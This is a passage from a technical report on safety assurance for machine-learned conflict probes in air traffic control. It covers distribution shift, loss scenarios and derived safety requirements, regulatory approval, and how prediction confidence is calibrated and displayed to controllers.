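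Seasonal winds change when flights reach a crossing, and storms make crews ask to leave their routes. *Handling Weather Uncertainty in Air Traffic Prediction through an Inverse Approach* (2025) aims to predict these deviations up to 60 minutes ahead. A storm affects many flights at once, and aircraft that normally fly far apart can converge on the gaps in it. A storm may last only a few hours, so a monthly average of prediction error could hide its effect.

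Weather inputs can also differ between testing and use. Hodgkin and colleagues calculated the wind and temperature for each flight along the path it had actually flown. They note that a live system would first need a rough prediction of that path. An error in that prediction could give the model the wrong weather from its first day in service.

Satellite-navigation interference can remove or falsify the positions that aircraft broadcast, which matters if a probe uses them. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026) tests a predictor of traffic volume by deleting aircraft from its test data and adding noise, without retraining the model. As more aircraft went missing, its accuracy fell much more slowly than that of comparable models. Testing without retraining is realistic, because real interference would also affect a model that had not been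 trained for it. But interference tends to affect a whole area, so deleting aircraft at scattered points would be a milder test. Petit and colleagues found that their method still worked with less frequent position reports, but only after they had retrained it on such data.

Retraining the model can change which flights it handles badly overnight, even if the traffic stays the same. For example, controllers may have learned that the conflict probe is unreliable for turboprops, so they check those flights themselves. The new version handles turboprops well but is worse at business jets. Unless someone tells the controllers, they will keep checking turboprops instead of business jets.

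### Why the recordings hide the shift

*The Silent Problem* (2022) cites a report that Instacart's model for predicting which groceries were in stock fell from 93% to 61% accuracy after March 2020, when shopping habits changed. A grocery service can measure such a drop because each order shows whether the item was on the shelf. A conflict probe's predictions can rarely be checked this way, because controllers resolve predicted conflicts before anyone can see whether they would have occurred.

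Suppose the example sector has five encounters a day like the one between A and B, and controllers resolve 99% of the conflicts. Over 200 days, the shift in climb rates raises the expected number of recorded losses of separation from about 0.2 to 1.6. Even without the shift, there is about a one-in-five chance of at least one loss in that time, so the engineers could infer very little from a single incident.

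The climb data are more informative, but interventions distort them too. Suppose controllers stop every climb at FL340 that is slower than 1,405 feet a minute. Above that height, the recordings contain only the faster climbs. Their average falls from about 2,020 to 1,790 feet a minute, so an engineer using only these data sees a drop of about 230 instead of 300. Data from below FL340 would show the full drop.

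Controllers' responses to the probe's warnings also change the recorded outcomes. Suppose the probe lists 100 pairs of aircraft, 40 of which would lose separation without intervention, and controllers resolve all 40. The recordings will show 100 warnings and no losses. Engineers who judge the warnings by the recorded distances will count all 100 as false alerts. If they also use those distances to retrain the model, the new version will learn that such pairs are safe.

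- **LS-16 (UCA-1):** For a year, tactical controllers stop northbound departures at FL340 whenever the probe warns about crossing traffic. Engineers then retrain the probe on that year's recordings, and the new version predicts that these departures will level off at FL340. The warnings disappear. A controller concludes that the crossing has become safer and lets A climb through B's height.

This resembles LS-5, in which the probe learned from controllers' habits. In LS-16, controllers form the habit by responding to the probe's warnings, so the more consistently they act on the warnings, the less evidence remains that the warnings were needed. No learned probe has operated long enough to show how strong this effect would be in practice.

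### Tests under changed traffic

Researchers can measure the effect of a shift by training a predictor on one season or airspace and testing it on another without retraining. A short search found no such test of a conflict probe, and no test of a trajectory predictor through the COVID-19 traffic collapse.

Some studies that appear to cover changing conditions do not test whether prediction error changes with them. Pepper and colleagues trained and tested their adaptive predictor on data from a single month. Hodgkin and colleagues drew both training and test flights from five random days in each month from May 2019 to April 2020. That period includes the start of the pandemic, but they report no separate error for the pandemic weeks. Research on automated driving offers a stricter design, as in *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which uses test data from cities that were absent from training.

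The clearest example of a change of airspace comes from *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025), in which Larsen, Ruocco and colleagues trained models on about 19,000 landings at Zurich and used them to generate landing paths for Dublin. They then retrained the models with increasing amounts of Dublin data. The table gives the results for their diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a path. The first measure compares the shapes of generated and real paths, and the second compares the two sets as a whole. Lower values are better for both.

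| Training data | Shape error | Difference between the sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich only | 118.2 | 1.23 |
| Zurich, then 5% of the Dublin data | 23.2 | 0.69 |
| Zurich, then 20% of the Dublin data | 22.9 | 0.68 |
| Zurich, then all the Dublin data | 15.9 | 0.67 |
| All the Dublin data, without Zurich | 29.1 | 0.66 |

A model given no Dublin data had about four times the shape error of one trained only on Dublin. Adding about 1,000 Dublin landings or fewer removed nearly all of the difference. This suggests that engineers could adapt a model to new airspace quickly, but even with all the Dublin data, errors that the average doesn't show remained on rarely used approaches, such as those from the south-west. The measures also ignore height, and Larsen and colleagues generated typical paths rather than predicting a particular aircraft's path.

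The best evidence from the pandemic is about predicting delays. *Early Detection of Night Curfew Infringements by Delay Propagation with Neural Networks* (Dalmau, Murgese and colleagues, 2021) describes a EUROCONTROL model trained on 280 days of 2019 to predict how late an aircraft's last flight of the day would arrive. On 60 other days of that year, its average error ranged from 9 to 18 minutes, depending on how far ahead it predicted. The error was very similar for June to December 2018 and changed little for January to May 2020.

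The model coped well with the collapse in traffic when judged by that error alone, but its advantage over EUROCONTROL's existing flow-management system was significantly smaller in 2020. Dalmau and colleagues found that the model's error was 13 to 46% lower than that system's in the 2019 test and 10 to 50% lower in 2018. With fewer flights in 2020, there were fewer knock-on delays and the existing system became more accurate. The learned model did not benefit in the same way, which Dalmau and colleagues attribute partly to its training on normal traffic.

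The error can therefore stay the same despite a shift if the task has become easier. The 2020 figures may also understate the effect, because the test period began more than two months before most European lockdowns, when there were still many flights. For a supervisor choosing between a learned and a conventional probe, the comparison between the two matters more than the learned probe's error alone.

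Giusti and colleagues studied delays at ten Brazilian airports from 2004 to 2018. The average share of delayed flights changed significantly in 8 to 11 of the 15 years, depending on how many years of data they compared. They also compared models trained once at the start with models retrained every year or only after a detected change. Retrained models were more common among the best performers.

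They also suggest that retraining too often or too rarely may reduce accuracy, but the evidence is weak because it comes mainly from differences between ten airports. The main finding also applies only partly to a conflict probe. An airline knows within hours whether a flight was late, so each retraining uses true outcomes. Retraining a probe just as often could repeatedly train it on outcomes that its own warnings had changed.

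### Predictors that adapt in use

Pepper and colleagues' adaptive predictor, published in January 2026, adjusts to each flight without retraining. In the shifted encounter, it would probably detect A's slow climb from the first few radar returns. This would make late alerts less likely, even if nobody had noticed that the whole fleet was climbing more slowly.

The method can adapt only after a climb has begun, which is too late for the planning controller, who may have agreed an entry height 15 minutes earlier. Pepper and colleagues note that the method can follow an aircraft only if its collection of models from past climbs is varied enough, and that a simpler Kalman filter adjusts more freely to new observations. The method restarts from this collection when the aircraft's speed differs from the estimate by more than 5 knots, so if the collection is out of date, each restart brings back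 the old assumptions.

Pepper and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar aircraft types to help with rare ones. This might also give a new type a better starting point, but only if it performs like the others.

### Searching for silent shifts

An analyst can look for these scenarios before a probe enters service by listing what the model assumes about traffic. The list should include every factor that the developers left out despite knowing it matters, such as mass or temperature, and anything that stayed the same throughout the training and test data. The analyst then asks what could make each assumption false and who would notice. The table below shows this analysis for the example sector.

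| Assumption | What could make it false | Would the inputs look unusual? | Who could notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures weigh about as much as in the training data | Fuller cabins or extra fuel | No | Tactical controller, from slow climbs |
| The air is no hotter than in the training data | A heatwave | Only if temperature is an input | Tactical controller, from slow climbs |
| Flights follow the usual routes | A new departure procedure or a storm | Usually, once aircraft leave the old paths | Both controllers |
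| Neighbouring sectors hand flights over at the usual heights | A new agreement between sectors | Not necessarily | Planning controller |
| Position reports are complete and correct | Satellite-navigation interference | Often, but false positions may look plausible | Supervisor, from several odd tracks at once |
| Warnings mean the same as last month | A retrained model | No | Engineers |

The last column should name someone who would see the effect and also know it matters. For the first assumption, nobody in the example sector does both. The tactical controller sees aircraft climbing slowly but does not know that the probe's predictions are based on a climb rate of 2,000 feet a minute. The engineers know the model's assumptions but see the new climb rates only when they next analyse recordings. The airline knows it has changed its fuelling policy but has no reason to tell the controller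 or the engineers.

- **LS-17 (UCA-2):** During a hot July, tactical controllers notice slow climbs and stop several departures early. They regard this as ordinary summer traffic and do not report it. The supervisor sees a normal status display and no complaints, and keeps the learned probe in use although the conventional one, which corrects for temperature, would warn earlier.
- **LS-18 (UCA-3):** The sector to the south starts handing departures over 2,000 feet lower than before. The planning controller knows about the agreement, but the engineers do not. The probe still predicts the old climb profile and shows no conflict for a flight that will now be climbing through the crossing traffic. The planning controller assumes that the probe takes the new agreement into account and accepts the flight's entry height.

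The analyst should also check whether the conventional probe depends on the same assumption. The conventional probe would do better in LS-17 only because it corrects for temperature. In LS-15, it could make much the same error as the learned probe because the BADA equation uses a generic mass for each aircraft type.

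## Turning loss scenarios into requirements

Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe control action into a constraint by negating it. UCA-6 becomes the constraint that the tactical controller must tell a crew to descend while there is still time to gain 1,000 feet of vertical separation. This is correct, but a controller who gets the warning too late cannot obey it. The loss scenarios show what has to change. In LS-1, the warning has to come earlier, which engineers can design for and test. The sector, the calculations and all the limits in the example requirements are again illustrative.

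### What makes a requirement testable

The requirement "the model shall be accurate" does not specify which flights it covers, which error matters or how large that error may be. Adding a number, as in "95% of height errors shall be below 300 feet", helps only a little because, like MTCD's detection targets, it does not limit which flights have the large errors.

A usable requirement names the condition in which it applies, the required behaviour, a limit, who is responsible and how to check it. For the late warning in LS-1, it could look like this:

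| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | A departure climbs through the height of crossing traffic, as A does in the encounter with B, at any steady rate from 675 to 1,400 feet a minute |
| Behaviour | The probe lists the pair on both controllers' displays |
| Limit | At least 155 seconds before the loss of separation |
| Responsible | The engineers who release the model |
| Check | A separate test team replays the encounter at each climb rate, for every aircraft type that uses the route |

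The limit is based on the time the controller needs, regardless of what the model can achieve. The faster A climbs, the less time there is to stop it at FL340. At 1,400 feet a minute, A passes FL340 after about 129 seconds. An aircraft responds 30 seconds after the controller starts speaking, so the controller has to start about 115 seconds before the loss of separation. The controller also needs 40 seconds to notice the warning, check the other traffic and decide, so the warning has to come about 155 seconds before the loss of separation.

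The next table applies this limit to the probe with a 5% warning threshold. Its predictor models climb rate with a mean of about 2,000 feet a minute and a standard deviation of 300.

| A's climb rate (feet a minute) | Warning time (seconds) | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 171 | Yes |
| 1,100 | 160 | Yes |
| 1,200 | 143 | No |
| 1,300 | 109 | No |
| 1,400 | 11 | No |

This probe would have passed a test at 1,100 feet a minute, the rate in LS-1. The faster climbs are closer to the predicted climb, so the estimated risk rises later. At 1,400 feet a minute the loss of separation is marginal, because A is already about 980 feet above B when the loss begins. At 1,300, A is only about 625 feet above B at that point.

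Lowering the threshold to 2% would satisfy the requirement at every rate in the table, but nearly all warnings at the start of a climb would then be false, so the analyst also has to set a limit on unneeded warnings. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the engineers have to change the design.

### Four scenarios traced to requirements

The table below traces one scenario each for missed, late, nuisance and silently shifted advice to safety requirements (SR) on design, display, monitoring and reversion. In LS-2 the controller did not enter a new clearance, and in LS-1 the aircraft climbed more slowly than the model predicted. In LS-9 the controller mistook a true warning for a routine one, and in LS-17 nobody connected a hot July with the shift in the probe's advice. SR-1 uses the altitude the crew has selected on the autopilot, which many aircraft transmit by Mode S.

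| No. | Scenario and area | Requirement | Responsible | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-1 | LS-2 (missed), design | When an aircraft's selected height differs from its entered clearance in two successive radar returns, the probe shall check for conflicts at both heights. | Engineers | Replay 200 recorded climbs with the clearance entry deleted |
| SR-2 | LS-2, display | Within 6 seconds of finding such a difference, the display shall mark the flight for the tactical controller. | Engineers | Timed simulator test |
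| SR-3 | LS-2, monitoring | Engineers shall count flights that pass their entered height by more than 300 feet, and investigate any week with more than 5 in 1,000. | Engineers | Audit of the weekly counts |
| SR-4 | LS-2, reversion | If more than 5% of flights transmit no selected height for 5 minutes, the supervisor shall have controllers compare cleared and entered heights by hand. | Supervisor | Exercise with the data feed cut |
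| SR-5 | LS-1 (late), design | When a departure climbs through crossing traffic at 675 to 1,400 feet a minute, the probe shall list the pair at least 155 seconds before the loss of separation. | Engineers | Replay at each rate and for each aircraft type |
| SR-6 | LS-1, display | The display shall set apart any warning that first appears with less than 155 seconds left, so that controllers notice it within 10 seconds in 95% of trials. | Engineers | Simulator trial with controllers |
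| SR-7 | LS-1, monitoring | Engineers shall investigate any aircraft type for which more than 5% of a month's warnings first appear with less than 155 seconds left. | Engineers | Audit of the monthly figures |
| SR-8 | LS-1, reversion | When a flight's climb rate over the last 30 seconds differs from the prediction by more than 400 feet a minute, the probe shall use the observed rate for that flight. | Engineers | Replay of slow and fast climbs |
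| SR-9 | LS-9 (nuisance), design | While both the entered clearance and the selected height keep a departure at least 1,000 feet below crossing traffic, the probe shall not list the pair. | Engineers | Replay a week of traffic |
| SR-10 | LS-9, display | Each warning shall show both cleared heights, so that controllers can tell within 5 seconds, in 95% of trials, whether a departure will level off below the other aircraft. | Engineers | Simulator trial with controllers |
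| SR-11 | LS-9, monitoring | Engineers shall review any crossing where controllers judge more than half of a sample of 50 warnings unneeded. | Engineers | Audit of the samples |
| SR-12 | LS-9, reversion | When the list holds more than 15 pairs for 5 minutes, the supervisor shall switch both controllers to the conventional probe together, if its list is shorter. | Supervisor | Exercise in heavy traffic |
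| SR-13 | LS-17 (shifted), design | On the hottest 5% of recorded days, which engineers keep out of training, the average error in climb rate shall not exceed 100 feet a minute for any aircraft type. | Engineers | Test on those days |
| SR-14 | LS-17, display | When the air is hotter than on any training day, the display shall inform both controllers and the supervisor within 1 minute. | Engineers | Feed in a false temperature |
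| SR-15 | LS-17, monitoring | After every 50 climbs by one aircraft type, the software shall alert the supervisor if the average climb rate below FL340 is more than 150 feet a minute from the prediction. | Engineers | Replay a simulated shift |
| SR-16 | LS-17, reversion | Within 10 minutes of that alert, the supervisor shall order reversion, unless the conventional probe's error for the same climbs is larger. | Supervisor | Unannounced exercise |

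SR-8 solves the problem that no threshold could solve. Every climb rate in the conflict range is at least 595 feet a minute below the predicted 2,000, so the probe would switch to the observed rate after 30 seconds and list the pair at once. That leaves at least 183 seconds, which satisfies SR-5 throughout the range. The switch would also occur in about 18% of normal climbs. Some of these aircraft would be climbing slowly only briefly, so engineers would have to count the extra false alerts before adopting SR-8.

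Some requirements can undermine others. If SR-9 relied on the entered clearance alone, it would remove the warning the controller needs in LS-2, where the entered clearance is out of date. Checking the selected height as well guards against this, unless the crew has set the wrong height or the aircraft does not transmit it. Someone who wrote the requirements for nuisance alerts without considering missed alerts would probably overlook this connection.

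In LS-2, reverting to the conventional probe would also not help, because that tool relies on the same missing entry. SR-4 therefore makes the controllers the fallback. A table like this should give the reason wherever switching tools would not help, since a supervisor might otherwise expect it to.

The table includes no requirement for controllers to be more vigilant. Such a requirement would have no testable limit, and controllers' attention was already stretched in several of the scenarios.

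Engineers can also read the table backwards. In LS-6, they raised the warning threshold after complaints, so the warning about A and B came too late. With the trace, anyone who proposes a new threshold can see that it affects SR-5, and through it LS-1 and UCA-6. They then have to repeat the replay before releasing the change.

### EUROCONTROL's safety support case

Krastev's 2021 safety support case for EUROCONTROL shows how an aviation organisation derived requirements for a learned predictor. It covers the Network Manager, the part of EUROCONTROL that processes flight plans, balances traffic against capacity and assigns transponder codes across Europe, but does not separate aircraft. The project was exploratory and preceded any decision on whether to put the predictor into service.

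The Network Manager's software calculates each flight's path and timing from BADA's climb and descent rates. The project would add an AI module that predicts those rates from past flights and passes them to the existing trajectory software, Curtain. Krastev treats this as a relatively simple change, with one new software component, one modified component, and no effect on people or procedures. Staff would still check whether trajectories looked realistic. A conflict probe would affect people, because controllers search for conflicts differently once they have one, though Krastev's description may be fair for flow management.

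The team used failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail and how that failure would affect the service. The summary refers to ten failure cases, which could cause six kinds of degraded service that the Network Manager had already defined: wrong output from each of its three services, or a complete interruption of each. Six technical and safety specialists, none listed as a controller, took part in the sessions, which also used guided brainstorming to identify possible causes.

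This produced 13 requirements, and an analysis of normal operation added five more. They fall into several groups:

| Subject | Requirements | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | R-01, R-05 | Curtain can calculate rates another way, for example from BADA, and has rules for when to do so |
| Detecting wrong predictions | R-02 to R-04, R-10 | The module returns an error code if it can detect an error; Curtain checks predictions against set criteria, which dedicated tests refine |
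| Learning and testing | R-06 to R-08, R-14, R-15 | Learning assurance, tests of the module and its software library, recognised technology, and evaluation on real flight plans before operation |
| Speed and computing resources | R-09, R-11, R-12, R-17 | An alarm for slow predictions, load tests, resource monitoring, and capacity for 100 requests a second |
| Software assurance and interfaces | R-13, R-16, R-18 | A set software assurance level, and a working connection between the module and Curtain |

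The fallback requirements are the most useful model for a conflict probe, because they made a conventional calculation part of the design from the start. Some other requirements are too vague to test. R-07 calls for "adequate tests" and R-15 for "correct generalisation capabilities", but neither defines how large an error counts as a failure. Only R-17 sets a numerical performance limit, and that limit is for speed rather than accuracy.

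The overall accuracy requirement is that learned rates shall "in general" improve calculated trajectories compared with BADA. Krastev explains that the team could not credibly estimate the gain before an operational evaluation, because the outcome also depends on controllers' instructions, aircraft weight, crew procedures and the actual weather. This requirement is not enough for separation, because the module could meet it and still be worse than BADA for one aircraft type.

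The monitoring criteria have a similar gap. They count cases of wrong output reported and investigated over 12 months, and measure recovery time from when the help desk receives a report. In LS-17 nobody files a report, so both measures would look perfect while predictions got worse.

The safety support case is also unfinished. Its columns for evidence that the module meets each requirement are empty, because the team left that step until there was a decision to implement the module. In a presentation later that year, EUROCONTROL (2021) listed climb and descent prediction among its joint work with EASA. A short search found no record that the Network Manager put the module into service.

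### The assumption that errors do not come in a row

The case rests on three assumptions. One, A-01, is that if the computer runs out of memory or processing power, this affects Curtain and other processes as well as the AI module. Another, A-03, is that Curtain will always calculate an alternative prediction for every flight, because that function has worked in operation for years.

A-02 is much weaker. It states that, by design, incorrect predictions for different flights cannot occur one after another. The justification is that software testing will reveal any such errors caused by the AI's design, and engineers will then improve the model. Testing can support this only for the conditions it covers, so it cannot exclude errors that begin when traffic changes after testing.

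The climb example shows how easily the assumption could fail. Krastev defines "incorrect" only as inaccurate or wrong, so suppose it means an aircraft climbs more than 600 feet a minute slower than predicted. With an average of 2,000 feet a minute and a standard deviation of 300, this happens in 2.3% of climbs. If the errors are independent, the predictions for two successive climbs are both incorrect about once in 1,900 times. A sector with 100 departures a day would see this about every 20 days, even without a shift.

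When the average falls to 1,700, 16% of the predictions are wrong, and two wrong predictions in a row occur about 2.5 times a day. The errors may cluster more than this, because a hot afternoon slows every departure at once.

The other safeguards might not help either. Curtain can fall back on BADA only if something detects that the prediction is wrong. A predicted climb of 2,000 feet a minute is plausible for an airliner, so a check for implausible values would miss the error each time it occurred.

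The consequences for flow management are probably modest. If many aircraft reach their cruising heights a minute or two late, the forecast number of flights in a sector may be slightly wrong, but controllers still separate the aircraft. In a conflict probe, the same errors could delay several warnings in one afternoon. Its developers should therefore replace A-02 with a monitored limit such as SR-15, which assumes that errors can occur in runs and specifies who responds when they do.

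### What approvers ask for

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 governs changes to the equipment, procedures and staffing of air traffic services. EUROCONTROL wrote a safety *support* case because the regulation has different rules for providers that do not separate aircraft, which must show that their service will behave, and continue to behave, only as specified. An organisation that controls traffic must carry out a full safety assessment, which means identifying hazards, setting safety criteria, and showing that the changed system meets them and will continue to do so. The example sector's provider would need a full assessment, and the chain from H-1 through the scenarios to requirements SR-1 to SR-16 could form part of it.

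The regulation is changing. In July 2026, EASA published *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2025-05 (A)* (2026) in connection with an opinion that proposes amendments as part of a regular update of the rules. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes two more tasks that affect the regulation, one on providers of air traffic data and one on consistency with other EU law.

EASA's guidance on AI adds learning assurance, which is evidence that the data and training process produced a model fit for its purpose. Conventional software development often follows a V, with engineers working down from requirements to code and then back up through tests at each level. EASA extends the V to a W. In the first half, developers set requirements for the learned part, collect and prepare data, choose and train a model, and verify it on data held back from training. In the second half,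 they turn the model into operational software, verify that it still behaves as the trained model did, independently check the data and learning steps, and test the result against the original requirements.

For LS-1, someone should notice during the first half that the data contain too few slow climbs. But following the steps does not guarantee doing them well. Pérez-Castán and colleagues used EASA's process for their Zurich detector, and the way they split their data still left doubt about the scores.

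Under EASA's classification, a conflict probe that informs controllers is a Level 1 system, which assists people without deciding for them. EASA's March 2024 concept paper covers this level. A newer version, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the framework to advanced automation and to techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are additional requirements for a particular product.

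Binding rules are less advanced. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. As part of this work, EASA may amend rules including Regulation 2017/373 and the regulation on assessing the conformity of air traffic equipment.

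Approvers' likely questions are already fairly clear. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how representative their data are, whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions, whether the expected human role is realistic, and how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment. SR-15 addresses the last question for one kind of shift.

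The same paper suggests that an AI tool used within an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. EASA does not apply this exemption to conflict probes, and a developer could not reasonably claim it for one, because controllers can verify a warning but nobody independently checks all the aircraft pairs that the probe leaves off the list.

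An industry standard for AI in both aircraft and ground equipment is also in development. EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment, is developing it as ED-324 with the American standards body SAE, which calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE released the draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists it as under development. Because it is a process standard, it would guide how developers build a probe and document the evidence, but they would still have to derive a limit such as 155 seconds from their own airspace.

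In the United States, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a list of approval requirements. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed until someone releases a new version, from learning AI, which continues to change while in use. The example sector's probe is learned AI, so its developers can test each version before release, but they have to repeat the tests every time they retrain it.

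## Specifying how confidence is displayed

SR-6, SR-10 and SR-14 put new information on the controllers' displays, but no requirement yet covers how uncertain the learned probe's predictions are, or whether a controller should see that uncertainty. A learned probe can estimate its own error, and designers often call this estimate "confidence", a word with several meanings. The sector, its loss scenarios, the worked calculations and the limits are again illustrative.

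### What "confidence" can mean

A tool may display confidence as the probability that two aircraft will lose separation if nobody intervenes, or as a range of predicted positions, such as the altitudes between which an aircraft will probably be in four minutes. Some tools also indicate when a flight is unlike those in the training data, in which case neither the probability nor the range deserves much trust.

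The encounter between A and B shows how the error estimate can determine whether the probe lists a pair. The aircraft conflict if A climbs at between about 675 and 1,405 feet a minute. Suppose the probe predicts that A will climb at 2,000 feet a minute. The probability of a conflict is about 2% if the standard deviation of the prediction error is 300 feet a minute, and about 11% if it is 500. With a warning threshold of 5%, the probe lists the pair at the start of the climb only with the larger standard deviation, although the predicted path is the same.

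A model that underestimates its own prediction error can fail to give a needed warning. If the true standard deviation is 500 and the model uses 300, about 113 of 1,000 such encounters will be conflicts, but the probe's calculated probabilities imply only 24.

### How software estimates its own error

A probabilistic model produces a spread of outcomes instead of a single one. The 2022 climb model by Pepper and colleagues uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a mean and a variance for each prediction. The team drew 100 possible climbs for each test flight and plotted a band two standard deviations either side of the mean.

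A probe could count how many of the 100 climbs bring A too close to B. But when the true probability is 2.4%, the count would be five or more nearly one time in ten by chance. If the probe drew new samples at every radar return, a warning with a 5% threshold would flicker on and off.

Conventional tools can use the same counting method. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*, repeatedly simulated each encounter with different winds, speeds and pilot reaction times, and used the share of simulations that ended in a conflict as the probability. They did not vary the climb rate, so their percentages would leave out the main uncertainty about A and B.

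An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately, for example on different samples of the data. Where the models disagree, they probably had too few similar flights to learn from. Suppose five models predict climb rates of 1,400, 1,800, 2,000, 2,200 and 2,600 feet a minute for a rare aircraft type. Their mean is 2,000 and the standard deviation between them is 400. If each model also expects individual flights to vary with a standard deviation of 300, the combined figure is

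$$\sqrt{300^2 + 400^2} = 500$$

and the conflict probability rises from 2% to about 11%. For a common type, five models that all predict about 2,000 would leave it at 2%. However, models trained on the same traffic can all be wrong together. After the change of fuelling policy in LS-15, they would still agree on 2,000.

Conformal prediction sets the width of a range from errors that a finished model has already made. Engineers run the model on $n$ flights that they kept out of training, called the calibration set, and sort the errors by size. For a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$, they take the error at position

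$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

and add it on both sides of each new prediction. With 199 calibration flights and a miss rate of 5%, this is the 190th smallest error. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the errors and works with any model. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applied it to predictions of road vehicles' paths. The original ranges, from an ensemble and a related method, missed their 95% target by more than the adjusted ones, which came close to it.

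A position range can put an upper limit on the probability of a conflict, though it does not directly give the probability itself. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) shows that if software keeps the predicted distance between two aircraft above the required minimum plus a margin, they can lose separation only when the error in their predicted relative position exceeds the margin. The chance of a loss is therefore no greater than the chance of such an error. Many errors that large would leave the aircraft further apart than predicted, so a display that presented this limit as the conflict probability would exaggerate the risk.

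Software can look for signs of unfamiliar traffic by checking whether an input such as temperature lies outside the training range, counting similar training flights, or measuring how much the predictions of an ensemble differ. None of these checks would detect the heavier departures in LS-15.

### Checking calibration

Engineers can check calibration most directly by grouping predictions by stated probability and counting the outcomes. Of 400 aircraft pairs marked 10%, about 40 should lose separation without intervention, and a count from 28 to 52 would be within normal chance variation. Live traffic contains too few unresolved conflicts for this check, so engineers have to check the predicted climbs instead, using the part of each climb that no controller has altered. About 95% of the observed climb rates should fall inside the predicted 95% band.

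Pepper and colleagues compared their learned bands with bands they produced by varying the aircraft's mass in BADA from its minimum to its maximum. The learned bands were about a third narrower. The paper's text gives the learned model's calibration error as 4.6% higher, but its table lists the error as slightly lower, at 0.1875 against 0.1923. On the usual scale for this measure, stated and observed frequencies typically differed by about 19 percentage points for both sets of bands. The estimate is rough because it comes from 45 test flights, but neither set seems well enough calibrated to support a warning threshold of 5%.

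A probability can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 24 in 1,000 departures like A conflict with crossing traffic, a probe that assigns each one a probability of 2.4% is perfectly calibrated but does not help the controller find the 24.

### Why conformal guarantees fail under distribution shift

The conformal guarantee requires exchangeable data, which means that the new flight is as likely as any calibration flight to have the largest error. Air traffic violates this assumption whenever aircraft start to behave differently from the calibration flights. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) calls the assumption minimal, which may be true for a fixed collection of runway images.

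In the climb encounter, errors with a standard deviation of 300 feet a minute give a 95% range of about 1,412 to 2,588. When heavier fuel loads reduce the average climb rate to 1,700, only 83% of climbs fall inside that range, but the display would still show 95%. Nearly all the extra misses are climbs slower than the range. These rise from 2.5% to 17% of all climbs, and almost all of them are conflicts.

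Researchers have developed variants of the method for shifted data, but these generally require some knowledge of how the data may change. Recalibrating on recent flights also helps, once there are enough flights under the new conditions.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all flights. If turboprops make up 5% of climbs, a range that covers 57% of turboprop climbs and 97% of the others still reaches 95% overall. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025), on automated driving, treats each kind of traffic scenario separately for this reason. A probe could do the same for each aircraft type, if it had enough flights of each.

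The guarantee also covers only one predicted moment, but a conflict can occur at any point along a path. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a simple remedy, which is to divide the permitted miss rate among the time steps. For 20 one-minute steps, a 5% miss rate over the whole path allows 0.25% per step. Calibrating to that rate requires at least 399 flights, and a rare aircraft type may not have that many. The paper instead gives each whole trajectory a single error score, which produces tighter ranges.

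*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the method to decide when to alert, so that the miss rate stays below a chosen value. This would be useful in a conflict probe, but engineers would need a calibration set of unresolved conflicts. If they created artificial conflicts, as in the Zurich study, the guarantee would apply only to conflicts of that kind.

### The display options

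| Display | What the controller has to do | How the controller could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | Read and compare figures that may change at each radar return | Dismiss 11% as negligible, although it means one conflict in nine such encounters |
| Graded warning | Notice a colour or symbol | Take a level of likelihood for a level of urgency |
| Band around the predicted path | Compare two bands in position, height and time | Treat the edge as a limit that the aircraft cannot cross |
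| Reason for the warning | Read a phrase or study a diagram | Believe a false alert because its reason sounds plausible |
| "No valid prediction" | Check the flight by hand | Take it to mean that there is no conflict |

A confidence number takes little space on the display, but it needs a definition. Controllers might reasonably assume that it accounts for the instruction they are about to give, when it describes what happens if they do nothing.

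Graded warnings are quicker to read. Nöhren and colleagues colour a conflict zone red when its probability exceeds 90%, orange from 40 to 90% and green below 40%. They chose these limits as working assumptions that users could adjust. The limits would be dangerous if applied to A and B. Both 2% and 11% would appear in green. If A climbs at 1,100 feet a minute and the probe assumes a standard deviation of 300, the pair turns orange 79 seconds before losing separation and red only 51 seconds before, which is slightly too late to send A back down.

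- **LS-19 (UCA-6):** The display shows A and B in green. The tactical controller takes green to mean "clear" and looks at the pair again only when it turns orange. Checking the other traffic and deciding takes 40 seconds, and the instruction to descend comes too late.

A band has a similar weakness. With a standard deviation of 300, the lower edge of A's 95% band passes just over 1,000 feet above B when the two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other. The controller sees a gap that meets the vertical minimum, although a conflict is still possible. With a standard deviation of 500, the band covers B's height. A controller checking A against B also needs the band to show the range of heights at one time, whereas Pepper and colleagues drew theirs to show the range of times at which an aircraft reaches each height.

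The reasons displayed with a warning can range from a few words to a full reconstruction. The cleared heights in SR-10 explain many warnings and take seconds to read. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a much more detailed interface, in which controllers can replay an agent's decisions step by step. Its designers intend this for training and for review after a scenario, which is probably where that much detail belongs.

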